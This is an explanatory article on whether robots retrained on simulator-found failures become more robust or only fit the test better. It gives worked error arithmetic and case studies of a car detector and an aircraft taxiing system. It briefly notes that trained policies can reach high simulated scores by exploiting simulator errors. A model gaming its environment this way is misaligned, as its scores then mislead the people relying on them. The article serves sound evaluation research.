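# Does simulator-generated training data make robots more robust? Separating better coverage from better fit to the test

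## How simulators produce training data for robots

Simulator-generated training data are images, sensor readings and actions that developers record in a virtual world and use to train robots, drones and vehicles. These machines are learning-enabled systems, in which a trained model does part of the perceiving, planning or controlling. Developers often look for virtual scenes in which the current model fails, add data from those scenes to its training set, retrain it and report a higher score. How much the higher score reflects a more robust machine depends partly on where the scenes came from.

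Developers use simulators mainly because data on rare and dangerous situations is hard to collect. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator for urban driving and gave the example of a child running onto the road ahead of a car, which nobody can responsibly stage. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered nearly 200 million miles on their own by the time the company announced a new simulator in February, but it still described some events, such as a tornado, as almost impossible to capture at scale (Waymo, 2026).

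A pavement delivery robot might drive well at noon but sometimes fail to detect pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk. Its developers could collect examples by sending it out every evening, but this would be slow because dusk is short, and dangerous because every useful event would be a near-collision with a person. In a simulator, they can put the sun just above the horizon, place a pedestrian in a dark coat at the kerb and repeat the encounter as often as they like.

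### What a simulator supplies

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines a simulator as a program that encodes a system's probabilistic behaviour and computes the states that follow from it. The record of one run is called a simulation trace, and developers use these traces as training data. A trace for the delivery robot might contain ten camera images per second, along with the robot's position, speed and collisions.

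To produce that trace, a renderer draws the image that a camera at a given spot would record, a physics engine computes how bodies move and collide, and other programs steer the pedestrians and cars. In CARLA, pedestrians follow a map that is weighted towards pavements and marked crossings but lets them cross the road anywhere.

These other agents have to react to the robot. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) compared replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, because the recorded cars move but don't respond to the vehicle. Engineers call this open-loop simulation. In a closed-loop simulation, a pedestrian stops when the robot swerves, so the robot's mistakes have consequences and its developers can see whether it recovers.

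Simulators can label training data with almost no extra work. A label is the correct answer attached to a training example, such as a box around each pedestrian in an image. People have to draw these boxes by hand on real photographs, but a simulator places every object itself, so it can output the exact boxes with the image. CARLA also provides the true distance to every surface and assigns each pixel to one of 12 classes, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. Current robot simulators do the same on a larger scale. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with more than 20 sensor types that labels its images automatically and runs many copies of a scene in parallel on graphics processors.

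One complete simulated situation, with its layout, objects, lighting, camera, physics and other agents, is an environment. Developers describe it by a short list of parameters. The first version of CARLA offered two lighting settings (midday and sunset) and nine kinds of weather, hence 18 combinations. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, a toolkit for finding failures in systems with learned components, call the set of all such lists an abstract feature space and contrast it with the space of raw pixels. For the delivery robot, six numbers might do:

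- height of the sun above the horizon
- cloud cover
- distance of the pedestrian from the kerb
- walking speed of the pedestrian
- brightness of the pedestrian's clothing
- tilt of the robot's camera

The simulator turns these six numbers into a street and then into images with hundreds of thousands of pixels. Developers can feasibly search over six numbers, whereas a search over pixels would mostly produce noise. But the list of numbers also limits what can appear in the images. It has no parameter for rain, so every pavement in the training data is dry, however many environments the developers generate.

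### The sim-to-real gap

No simulator copies the world exactly. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, a mismatch between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, a difference in how well one policy does in the two. (A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.) If J is the policy's expected score, the performance gap is

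|J(simulator) − J(real world)|.

Writers use "sim-to-real gap" for either quantity, but the difference in performance is the one that matters for judging a retrained robot. A delivery robot that completes 95 of 100 simulated trips and 80 of 100 real ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

The gap between simulation and reality comes from the physics, the sensors and the motors. Simulators often assume that bodies are perfectly rigid and that motors respond instantly. Fast renderers omit lens flare, and many simulators add the same simple random noise to every sensor reading, although real noise varies with lighting. Both shortcuts are directly relevant to a robot that fails when the sun is low. Training also rewards behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can reach excellent simulated scores by exploiting such errors. They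 also point out that a simulator doesn't have to copy reality perfectly, since a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer to the real world. Much of the work on generating environments aims to produce such policies.

### Random sampling

A generator is the procedure that chooses environments. The simplest generator draws each parameter from a fixed distribution without regard to where the system fails. The best-known form of such random generation is domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network that locates objects on a table from a single camera image. For every training image they drew afresh:

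- the positions and textures of the objects, and between zero and ten distractor objects
- the textures of the table, floor, background and robot
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the number, position and shininess of the lights
- the noise added to the image

The label for each picture was the object's true coordinates, read from the simulator. The textures were flat colours, gradients and checkerboards, with no attempt at realism. The idea was that a network trained on enough variation would treat a real photograph as one more variant. The training distribution therefore only has to be wide enough to include the situations the system will meet in use. It need not otherwise resemble the deployment distribution, which is those situations and how often each occurs.

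Liu and David distinguish visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. The delivery robot mostly needs visual randomization.

Even when simulator data is randomized, someone chooses the centre and width of every distribution, often knowing what the test will look like. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that practitioners usually calibrate the simulator to the physical system before randomizing around it. Tobin and colleagues placed the virtual camera by hand to roughly match the real one, then varied its position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres.

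Random sampling is wasteful. Suppose the robot fails only when three conditions occur together, namely a particular half-hour of dusk, a heavily overcast sky (one draw in ten) and very dark clothing (also one in ten). If the simulator draws the time of day uniformly and the three conditions independently, 1 environment in 4,800 has all three.

### Search for failures

Targeted generation looks for environments in which the current system fails or nearly fails. Dreossi and colleagues call a sampler passive if it ignores the results of earlier runs and active if those results guide its next choice. An active search for the delivery robot could go like this:

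1. The program draws eight environments from a bell-shaped distribution centred on an ordinary afternoon.
2. The robot drives through each environment four times, because its behaviour varies a little between runs.
3. A monitor gives each environment a score, for instance the share of runs that ended in failure or the smallest distance between robot and pedestrian.
4. The program shifts the distribution towards the environments with the worst scores and draws eight more.

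A pass-or-fail score gives the search no direction until it happens upon a failure. If the score is instead a distance that shrinks from two metres to half a metre as the sun goes down, the search can move towards dusk before any run has failed. For this reason, VERIFAI's monitor can report by how much a run satisfied or broke a rule.

Searches of this kind tend to keep finding similar counterexamples. A search might return a thousand dusk scenes that all show the same coat at the same corner. Dreossi and colleagues observe that active samplers are efficient at producing similar counterexamples, whereas passive samplers suit developers who want a diverse set.

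*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for varied environments in which a robot's model fails. The model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The search varies 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera pose, light position, and background and reflection colours. For each environment, the program records the model's internal activations at the start of a run, compresses them to two dimensions and uses the result to assign the environment to a cell in a 100 by 100 grid. It scores each new environment by how far the model's failure rate there exceeds the cell's threshold. That threshold rises as hard environments accumulate in the cell, so the tenth variation on a known failure scores lower than a moderately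 hard environment in an empty cell.

An unconstrained search also finds failures that are useless for training, such as a van parked across the whole pavement. To avoid these, Zhao and colleagues add a repair step that moves objects back when a change has broken the meaning of the instruction (a bowl "next to" a plate has to stay near the plate). They also give an environment a failure score of zero, as if it were easy, when all four runs in it fail, because the task may be impossible there.

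The adversarial form of targeted generation goes back to Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Here a second learned policy, the adversary, takes the place of the search program. It pushes on the simulated robot during the run, for example with forces on the feet of a walking figure. Whatever reward r the robot's policy receives at a given moment, the adversary receives −r. Training alternates: the robot's policy improves for a number of rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary improves while the robot's policy stays fixed. Written as a formula, the robot's policy μ and the adversary ν approach

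max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν),

where R is the robot's total expected reward. The developer sets the maximum force, since an adversary that is too strong makes the task impossible and the training unstable. Pinto and colleagues also explain why the adversary has to keep learning: against a fixed one, the robot's policy could overfit to that adversary's particular pushes. A robot can, in other words, become good at one generator's difficulties without becoming robust in general.

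### Learned generators

The third kind of generator is a trained model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, defines world models as predictive representations of how environments evolve under actions. A video world model receives the latest camera frames and the robot's next action and predicts the frames that follow. The robot's policy takes the predicted frames as input and outputs another action, and the cycle repeats. Because the model learns from recorded video how scenes look and behave, nobody has to build the scene or program its physics by hand.

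Waymo's new simulator adapts Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce lidar readings (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can control it by setting the vehicle's driving actions, changing the layout of roads and other road users, or writing a prompt that changes the time of day or the weather. For the delivery robot, a prompt could turn a recording of a street at noon into the same street at dusk. Waymo argues that a model trained only on a company's own drives is limited by what those drives captured, while Genie 3 was trained on a far wider range of video. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) also describes such models as a source of training data for rare cases.

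A model that outputs only video doesn't record exactly where each object is, so labels have to come from the layout engineers specified or from another model. Waymo acknowledges that keeping quality stable gets harder as a simulation runs longer. The rarer the event, the less real footage there is to check the generated version against.

Researchers also use these models to evaluate robot policies. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists robot data generation and policy evaluation among the models' main applications, and *DeltaWorld* (2026) describes a growing number of studies that estimate a policy's performance by running it inside a generated video world.

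### Where the correct answers come from

An environment in which the robot fails is not yet training data. Something has to supply what the robot should have perceived or done.

For perception tasks, the simulator supplies the correct labels. If a delivery robot's detector misses a simulated pedestrian at dusk, the simulator has already recorded the correct bounding box for that pedestrian.

Training data for actions is harder to produce, because no file contains the right way to steer. One solution is to have the network copy an expert. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove a simulated car with a physical steering wheel and pedals, and a network learned to copy the recorded actions. Copying an expert includes copying their habits, and this driver avoided collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. The expert can also be a program. Aljalbout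 and colleagues describe teacher policies that train with privileged information, such as the exact position of every object. A student policy that has only sensor data then learns to imitate the teacher.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without examples of correct actions. The policy tries actions and receives a reward based on how well they turn out. Dosovitskiy and colleagues rewarded speed and progress towards the goal, and subtracted points for collision damage and for straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. Trial and error is slow, and their training took 10 million simulation steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. It would also be dangerous to start this training among real pedestrians.

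Zhao and colleagues train the model to imitate its own successful runs. If the robot arm completes a task in at least one of four runs, they keep the shortest successful run. Environments where all four runs fail contribute no data. The data therefore cover only tasks the model can already complete at least occasionally, so a delivery robot that never stopped for someone in a dark coat would not learn to do so from this method.

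### The retraining loop

Developers combine these pieces in a cycle. They test the current system, which serves as the baseline, and collect the environments in which it fails. They attach correct answers, add the new examples to the training set, retrain and test again. Many keep some of the old data so that the system does not lose earlier abilities. Zhao and colleagues, for example, add back 10% of the model's original training data for the default tasks.

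Developers also have to decide which failures to add. VERIFAI stores them in an error table with one row per failure and one column per environment parameter. The delivery robot's developers could see from such a table that nearly every failure involves a low sun and dark clothing. Dreossi and colleagues either pick rows at random, pick the rows most similar to one another, or generate new examples along the directions in which the failures vary. Picking similar rows concentrates the new data on one weakness, while picking at random spreads it across the failures the search found.

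Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the company's own account of the same cycle. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in records from real roads, and engineers generate better behaviour for those events as training data. The retrained Driver is then tested in the Simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. The failures come from real traffic, unlike those in a purely simulated cycle. But the Simulator is used for both training and testing, and the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one underlying model.

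The generator that supplies the training data often supplies the test as well. For example, the delivery robot's developers might retrain on 2,000 dusk scenes from their search and then test on 500 more scenes from the same search. A higher score can then mean that the robot fails less often across conditions it used to handle badly (a coverage gain), or only that its training data now resemble the test more closely (a fit gain).

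## Better coverage and better fit to the test: definitions and arithmetic

Better coverage and better fit to the test can raise a test score by the same amount, because the score is an average over easy and hard scenes, and whoever builds the test decides how many of each to include. Writing out that average shows which part of a gain would remain on a different test.

### Error as a weighted sum

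Suppose the developers of the delivery robot sort the situations it can meet into conditions, such as "noon, dry pavement" or "dusk, dark clothing, dry pavement". Call one condition z. Let q(z) be the share of test scenes that fall under it, and e_f(z) the share of those scenes in which model f fails. The error of model f on test Q is then

R_Q(f) = Σ q(z) e_f(z),

where the sum runs over all conditions and the weights q(z) add up to 1.

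Reliability engineers use the same formula. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the unreliability of a robot's image classifier as the probability that it misclassifies the next input, weighting each possible input by how often it comes up in use. Software engineers call these frequencies the operational profile, which is another name for the deployment distribution. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells, estimates the classifier's reliability in each, and combines the estimates using the operational profile. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment* (2022) extends the approach to robots trained by reinforcement learning, which can follow many trajectories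 from different starting states.

The gain of a retrained model f over the baseline f₀ is the difference between two such sums:

G_Q(f) = R_Q(f₀) − R_Q(f) = Σ q(z) [e_f₀(z) − e_f(z)].

Retraining determines the differences in the brackets, but the weights in front of them come from the test. The same retrained model therefore has different gains on tests that weight the conditions differently. A 20-point cut in error from retraining is an incomplete result without the test's weights.

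### One pair of models, two rankings

The robot's developers have retrained it in two ways and want to know which model to use. They divide driving conditions into three regions. Region A is ordinary daytime driving. Region B is dusk with dark clothing, which their generator produces in large numbers. Region C is rain, which is as hard for the baseline as Region B, but the generator can't produce it.

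Their generator-made test consists of 20% region A and 80% region B. On the street, the robot spends 90% of its trips in region A and 5% in each of the other regions. The table gives the share of trips that fail.

| | A: ordinary | B: generated | C: hard, never generated | Generator-made test (0.2 / 0.8 / 0) | Deployment (0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 40% | 40% | 33% | 8.5% |
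| Model 1 | 8% | 10% | 42% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 18% | 25% | 15.4% | 6.65% |

Model 1's error on the generator-made test is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6%, which is almost six percentage points lower than model 2's and less than a third of the baseline's. In deployment, however, model 2 performs best of the three, and model 1 performs worse than the baseline.

The reversal happens because the test and deployment weight the regions differently. Model 1 fails 30 points less often than the baseline in region B (dusk scenes), which lowers its overall failure rate by 24 points on the generator-made test but only 1.5 in deployment. It fails 3 points more often in ordinary driving, perhaps because the new data crowded out the old, and this raises its overall failure rate by 0.6 points on the test and 2.7 in deployment. If it never rained, model 1 would beat the baseline only where dusk scenes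 made up more than one eleventh of all trips, and model 2 only where they made up more than three elevenths.

Model 2's gain shrinks too, from 17.6 points on the generator-made test to 1.85 in deployment. The baseline fails on only 8.5% of real trips, which leaves much less to improve, so the smaller gain alone doesn't show better fit to the test. Region C, the rain region, is more informative because neither model trained on it. Model 2's failure rate there is 15 points lower than the baseline's, so some of what it learned from dusk carries over to rain, which is a coverage gain. Model 1 fails slightly more often in the rain than the baseline does.

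A test built to be hard can also include easy conditions that raise its scores. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) trained and tested simulated agents in three versions of each task: one with fixed default physics, one with random variation around the defaults, and an "extreme" one with values further out. A two-legged runner that learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded in 96.6% of runs under default physics and in 95.0% when it trained and tested on random variation, but its combined score on tests unlike its training was 38.5%. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, however, another algorithm scored higher on the unfamiliar tests (89.7% combined) than under default physics (79.8%). Packer and colleagues traced this to the extreme version, where many of the settings gave the car a strong push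 that made the hill easy to climb.

### When fit is a real gain

Fitting the test is a problem only to the extent that the test differs from deployment. If the delivery company ran its robots only on dry winter evenings, with dark coats at dusk on 80% of trips, the generator-made weights would match the deployment weights. Model 1's gain would still come from training data that resemble the test, but the test would also resemble real trips. Model 1 would fail on 9.6% of those trips and model 2 on 15.4%, so the company should choose model 1.

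For this to hold, both the weights and the errors within each condition have to match. For example, a simulated dusk has to be about as difficult for the robot as a real one. Because of the sim-to-real gap, the errors can differ even when the developers know exactly how often dusk occurs.

Developers also have good reasons to build tests that don't mirror deployment. A random sample of 1,000 real trips would contain only about 50 at dusk with dark clothing, too few for a precise estimate, so it makes sense to test more of them. This does no harm if the developers publish the error for each region, because anyone can then reweight the errors to match deployment. But reweighting can't recover the error for a region that has zero weight in the test. The generator-made test contains no rain, so it can't be used to estimate the 42% error there.

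Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Targeted generation is debug testing, so a score on the scenes it finds is useful for checking a repair but misleading if developers report it as an estimate of the failure rate in use.

### Tests made of the baseline's own failures

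Many developers test a retrained model on the same scenes, or kinds of scene, in which the baseline failed. Such a test can show a large gain even when the retrained model is no better than the baseline.

Suppose two models are run on the same 1,000 scenes and each fails on 200. Suppose also that their failures are independent, so the second model fails on 20% of the scenes the first model failed and 20% of those it passed. On a test made up of the first model's 200 failures, the first model scores 0% by construction. The second fails on 40 of them and scores 80%. It also fails on 160 of the 800 scenes that the first model passed. If the second model is a retrained version of the first, retraining has fixed 160 failures and introduced 160 new ones, but the test includes none of the new ones.

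The size of the selection effect depends on how many failures the models share. If the second model fails on a share r of the first model's failures, it scores 1 − r on the test. Assuming that the models fail independently is extreme, because some scenes are hard for every model. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassified them. A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, got only 2.17% of them right, so the two networks shared nearly all of these failures. On a test like that, the selection effect is small, and it would be hard to attribute a large gain to it. Between these extremes, a rise from 0% to 40% could come from a model that is no better overall but shares only 60% of the baseline's failures.

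Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary and removed the questions from four test sets that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representations. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and every model scored 45% or lower after filtering with the strongest adversary. Scores fell most for models that shared the adversary's pretrained base, and the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. In robotics, the baseline plays the adversary's role whenever the test is built from the baseline's own failures.

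Chance makes this problem worse for robots, because the same robot can succeed on one run and fail on another in the same environment. If it fails half the time at a street corner, a search may record one failure there and add the corner to the test. When the developers rerun the unchanged baseline, it will succeed there half the time and appear to have improved. Rerunning the baseline is therefore a basic control in any experiment on retraining.

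### Near-duplicates in training and test data

The tests so far were misleading because of the scenes chosen. Near-duplicates cause a different problem. They lower the error e_f(z) on test scenes below what the model would achieve on fresh scenes of the same kind, so the score can be too good even when the weights are perfect.

The clearest recent evidence comes from driving. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1 lie within four metres of a training scene. NAVSIMv1 is a standard benchmark of recorded drives for models that plan a path directly from sensor data. They divided the recordings by area, so that training and test scenes came from different places, and trained models on both the original split and the new one. They then compared the models on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither split had used for training.

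DiffusionDrive, which plans from camera and lidar data, scored 87.45 out of 100 after training on the original division and 81.39 after training on the geographic one. The gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training data had passed the same spot in the same direction. Elsewhere it was 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model without sensors, which can't recognize a place, lost only 1.5 points overall. The models with the original training data could also draw parts of the road that no camera had captured almost as accurately as the visible parts. This is strong evidence that they had memorized the places.

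A conventional comparison would have hidden most of the difference. When each DiffusionDrive model was tested on the test set from its own split of the data, the scores were 87.7 and 85.6, only 2.1 points apart, because the two test sets had different mixes of cities and situations.

Other results suggest that overlap doesn't always matter this much. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of another driving model and found no drop on a benchmark that partly uses re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models on the original recordings and found drops of about 11 points in Pittsburgh, but they leave open whether the effect would also appear with re-rendered scenes. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar benchmark from an Indian city, also has test scenes that overlap with training scenes. Its best model scored 71.28 on the full test and 71.29 on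 the 180 scenes without overlap, and the ranking of the models barely changed. The two groups of scenes came from different mixes of routes, so the comparison isn't perfect, but if overlap had greatly inflated the scores, the difference in routes would have had to offset that almost exactly.

Overlap is common enough that developers should check for it:

- *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of 128 datasets in a popular collection of time series. In 17 of them, some test examples were exact copies of training examples. In the other 24, the two sets shared a source, such as the same recorded subject.
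- In one mapping benchmark, about 93% of the test images were also in the training set, according to *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023). Some methods had learned the data so closely that they reproduced its labelling mistakes.
- *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found overlap in every dataset it analysed, though for the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rate was below 2%.

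Simulators make near-duplicates easy to produce, especially when a search keeps returning variations on one failure. Suppose the delivery robot's search yields 2,500 scenes, made up of 100 small variations on each of 25 situations. If the developers pick 2,000 scenes at random for training and keep the other 500 for testing, each situation will have about 80 variations in the training set and 20 in the test set. No scene appears in both sets, but the robot has trained on all 25 situations before it is tested. Putting all the variations of a situation in the same set would remove this overlap.

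Here too, whether the gain is real depends on the deployment. Memorizing particular streets helps a taxi that drives them every day, but a company can infer little from that gain about how the car will do in a new city.

### The own-generator advantage

With two generators, developers can measure part of the fit directly. They retrain one copy of the robot on environments from generator a and another on environments from generator b, then test both copies on new environments from each. The result is a cross-generator table, and researchers have published such tables for car detectors and robot arms. Let S_ij be the success rate on test set i of the model that trained on generator j. The own-generator advantage is

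H = ½ [(S_aa − S_ab) + (S_bb − S_ba)].

Each bracket compares two models on the same test, so the test's difficulty cancels out. If one model is better overall, that raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount, so averaging the brackets removes the effect. Suppose each success rate is the sum of how easy the test is (t_i), how good the model is overall (m_j) and a bonus h if the test and the training data come from the same generator. The brackets are then m_a − m_b + h and m_b − m_a + h, and their average is h.

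Invented numbers for the delivery robot show why the correction matters:

| | Model from generator a | Model from generator b |
|---|---|---|
| Test from generator a | 90% | 78% |
| Test from generator b | 70% | 74% |

The model trained on data from generator A scores 20 points lower on generator B's test than on generator A's. This gap overstates overfitting because generator B's test is harder for both models. Their average score is 72% on generator B's test and 84% on generator A's, which accounts for 12 of the 20 points. The rest is the own-generator advantage, which is ½ [(90 − 78) + (74 − 70)] = 8 points.

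H doesn't include a baseline, so it can't show whether retraining helped. Both models might be far better than the original robot or worse than it. A positive H is also compatible with real learning, since a model trained on dusk should do better at dusk than one trained on fog. H measures how much of what a model learns is specific to the generator it trained on. H is also hard to interpret when scores are near the maximum, because a test on which both models score 99% leaves almost no room for an advantage.

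The most serious omission in H is the effect of anything the two generators share. If both use the same simulator, the robot may learn to recognize pedestrians by the unnaturally sharp outlines in its images. Both models would then score higher on both tests. If every number in the table rose by five points, H would still be 8. A low H is therefore good evidence against fit to one generator, but only a test from outside the simulator can detect fit to the simulator itself.

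### Why errors change between the test and the street

When a model does worse in deployment than on its test, developers need to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the change in error between two distributions into three parts. The training data comes from the starting distribution, P, and the paper measures error on P with held-out examples, much as a generator-made test does. The target distribution, Q, is the distribution of the data in deployment.

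The method compares errors on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both P and Q. If p(z) and q(z) are the shares of condition z in the two distributions, its share in S is proportional to

p(z) q(z) / (p(z) + q(z)).

Write e_P(z) and e_Q(z) for the model's error in condition z under each distribution. The change in error, R_Q(f) − R_P(f), is the sum of:

- harder but familiar cases: Σ s(z) e_P(z) − Σ p(z) e_P(z)
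- a changed relation between inputs and outcomes: Σ s(z) [e_Q(z) − e_P(z)]
- unfamiliar cases: Σ q(z) e_Q(z) − Σ s(z) e_Q(z)

The intermediate quantities cancel when the three lines are added, so nothing is left over.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, using a model that predicted whether a person was employed. A model trained in West Virginia was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. A change in the relation between the recorded features and employment accounted for 6.3 points of the loss, harder but familiar cases for 0.8, and unfamiliar cases for 1.4. They had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

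A second model was trained only on people aged 25 or under. Nearly all of its loss on the general population, 17.2 points, came from unfamiliar cases, and training on people of all ages raised its accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, harder but familiar cases accounted for more of the loss. In that case, giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

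In the three-region example, P is the generator-made test and Q is deployment. We assume that simulated and real scenes of the same region are equally difficult. The shared distribution is then 78% region A and 22% region B, with no rain. Model 1 fails on 9.6% of trips on the generator-made test, 8.4% under the shared distribution and 9.8% in deployment. The decomposition gives −1.2 points for familiar cases, which are easier in deployment, and +1.4 for unfamiliar ones, mainly rain. These differences nearly cancel, so a developer who saw only the 9.6% and 9.8% might overestimate how well the test predicts deployment.

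The calculation so far assumes that simulated and real dusk are equally difficult. If model 1 failed on 25% of real trips in region B instead of 10%, the changed relation would contribute about 3.4 points (22% of 15). More simulated dusk scenes of the same kind might do little to reduce this part of the error.

Making the two kinds of data look alike isn't a sure remedy either. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a satellite-image classifier to form internal features that look the same for old and new images. An ordinary classifier lost 7.4 points on the newer images, almost all of it from familiar and unfamiliar cases. The method reduced the loss from those two parts to 1.7 points in total, but the loss from the changed relation rose from roughly zero to 5.3 points. Matching features no longer indicated the same kind of land use, and the overall loss was nearly as large as before.

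The decomposition requires the two data distributions to overlap. Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which distribution each example came from, and give the most weight to examples it can't classify confidently. If the classifier can always distinguish the two distributions, there is no shared distribution and the method fails. This could easily happen with raw camera images, since a classifier may readily recognize rendered pictures.

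Developers could compare environment parameters instead, because the method accepts any description of a case, but the result would then depend on what the description includes. The delivery robot's six parameters don't include rain, so a wet street at dusk and a dry one can have identical entries. The method would attribute the extra failures on the wet street to a changed relation, as it did when education was missing from the census data, although the problem is that the robot's training didn't include rain. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that changed relations are the main cause of lost performance across many real datasets, and proposes a way to find the few features responsible, though it can only choose among features that someone has recorded.

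## A car detector and an aircraft taxiing system retrained on generated failures

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley retrained two systems on failures generated in simulators: a network that finds cars in road images and a Boeing prototype that steers an aircraft along a runway. Both networks are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because the researchers published scores on the original tests as well as the failure tests, and in one experiment compared targeted images with the same number of random ones.

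### Adding failures to a car detector's training set

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, retrained squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in real time. Their generator pastes one to three cars, chosen from 36 models, onto a picture of one of 35 roads. Fourteen numbers set the road, the cars and their positions, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour.

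They scored the detector on precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of cars that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together.

After training on 1,500 random images, the detector averaged 98% on both measures on 750 new random images. The researchers then collected images on which either measure fell below 75%, which they call counterexamples. They sampled in four ways:

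- uniform random sampling
- a Halton sequence, which spreads samples more evenly than chance would
- cross-entropy sampling, an active search that shifts its distribution towards failures
- random sampling with a minimum distance between failures, to keep them varied

Of the four methods, only cross-entropy sampling steers towards failures, but for each one the researchers kept only the images that the detector got wrong. Each method supplied 1,500 of these counterexamples. The researchers added half of them to the training set and used the rest as a test set. For comparison, they trained another detector with classical image augmentation, which meant cropping, mirroring and blurring half of the original training images.

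The table gives each detector's precision on the four sets of counterexamples.

| Training data | Random test | Halton test | Cross-entropy test | Spaced-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 61.7% | 62.8% | 37.2% | 74.3% |
| With classical augmentation | 69.1% | 68.2% | 39.2% | 78.2% |
| With random counterexamples | 76.3% | 75.2% | 58.9% | 84.8% |
| With Halton counterexamples | 79.2% | 78.4% | 56.4% | 86.5% |
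| With cross-entropy counterexamples | 77.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| With spaced-out counterexamples | 75.2% | 75.6% | 60.6% | 86.8% |

Counterexamples raised precision by an average of 14 to 16 points across five tests, the fifth of which mixes all four kinds. Classical augmentation raised it by 5. Recall rose by 14 to 15 points with three of the samplers, but by only 6 with cross-entropy sampling.

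The last four rows form a cross-generator table, from which we can calculate the own-generator advantage. For Halton and cross-entropy sampling, the advantage is ½ [(78.4 − 76.3) + (61.4 − 56.4)] = 3.55 points of precision, the largest of the six pairs of samplers. The average over all six pairs is 1.3 points for precision and 2.3 for recall. So most of what the detectors learned from one sampler's failures also helped with the others' failures.

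But the four tests share two features that this calculation can't account for. They use the same renderer, and they consist of images that the original detector got wrong. Any newly trained detector will tend to do better on such images. The row for classical augmentation gives a rough idea of how much better, because that detector's precision rose by 5 points without training on any counterexamples. Even if that whole gain came from how the researchers selected the test images, the counterexamples would still account for about 10 more points.

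Some of those 10 points may come from the larger training set. The researchers added 750 new images to a set of 1,500, but they don't report results for a detector trained with 750 extra random images, easy ones included. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the search for failures contributed.

### Repeating the search

The failure tests also represent very little of what the generator produces. Uniform sampling found only 103 counterexamples in 10,000 images, about 1%. Even fixing every one of these failures would hardly change the detector's score on ordinary images.

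In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues searched for failures at random, retrained the detector on them and searched again, for three rounds. On the original 750 test images, precision rose from 98.5% to as much as 99.7%, and recall from 98.4% to 99.7%. These images weren't chosen because the original detector failed on them, so the gain is more trustworthy, though the training set also grew with each round.

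The search times are perhaps the best evidence that the detector improved. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. Because they sampled at random, longer searches roughly indicate rarer failures, provided that each round needed a similar number of them. In each round they looked for the current detector's failures, so the search would not have slowed if retraining had only replaced old failures with new ones.

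Some of the improvement was lost in later retraining. The best detector from the second round had a precision of 86% on the first round's failures. The third round produced four detectors, each trained with a different number of added counterexamples, and their precision on the same images ranged from 71% to 84%.

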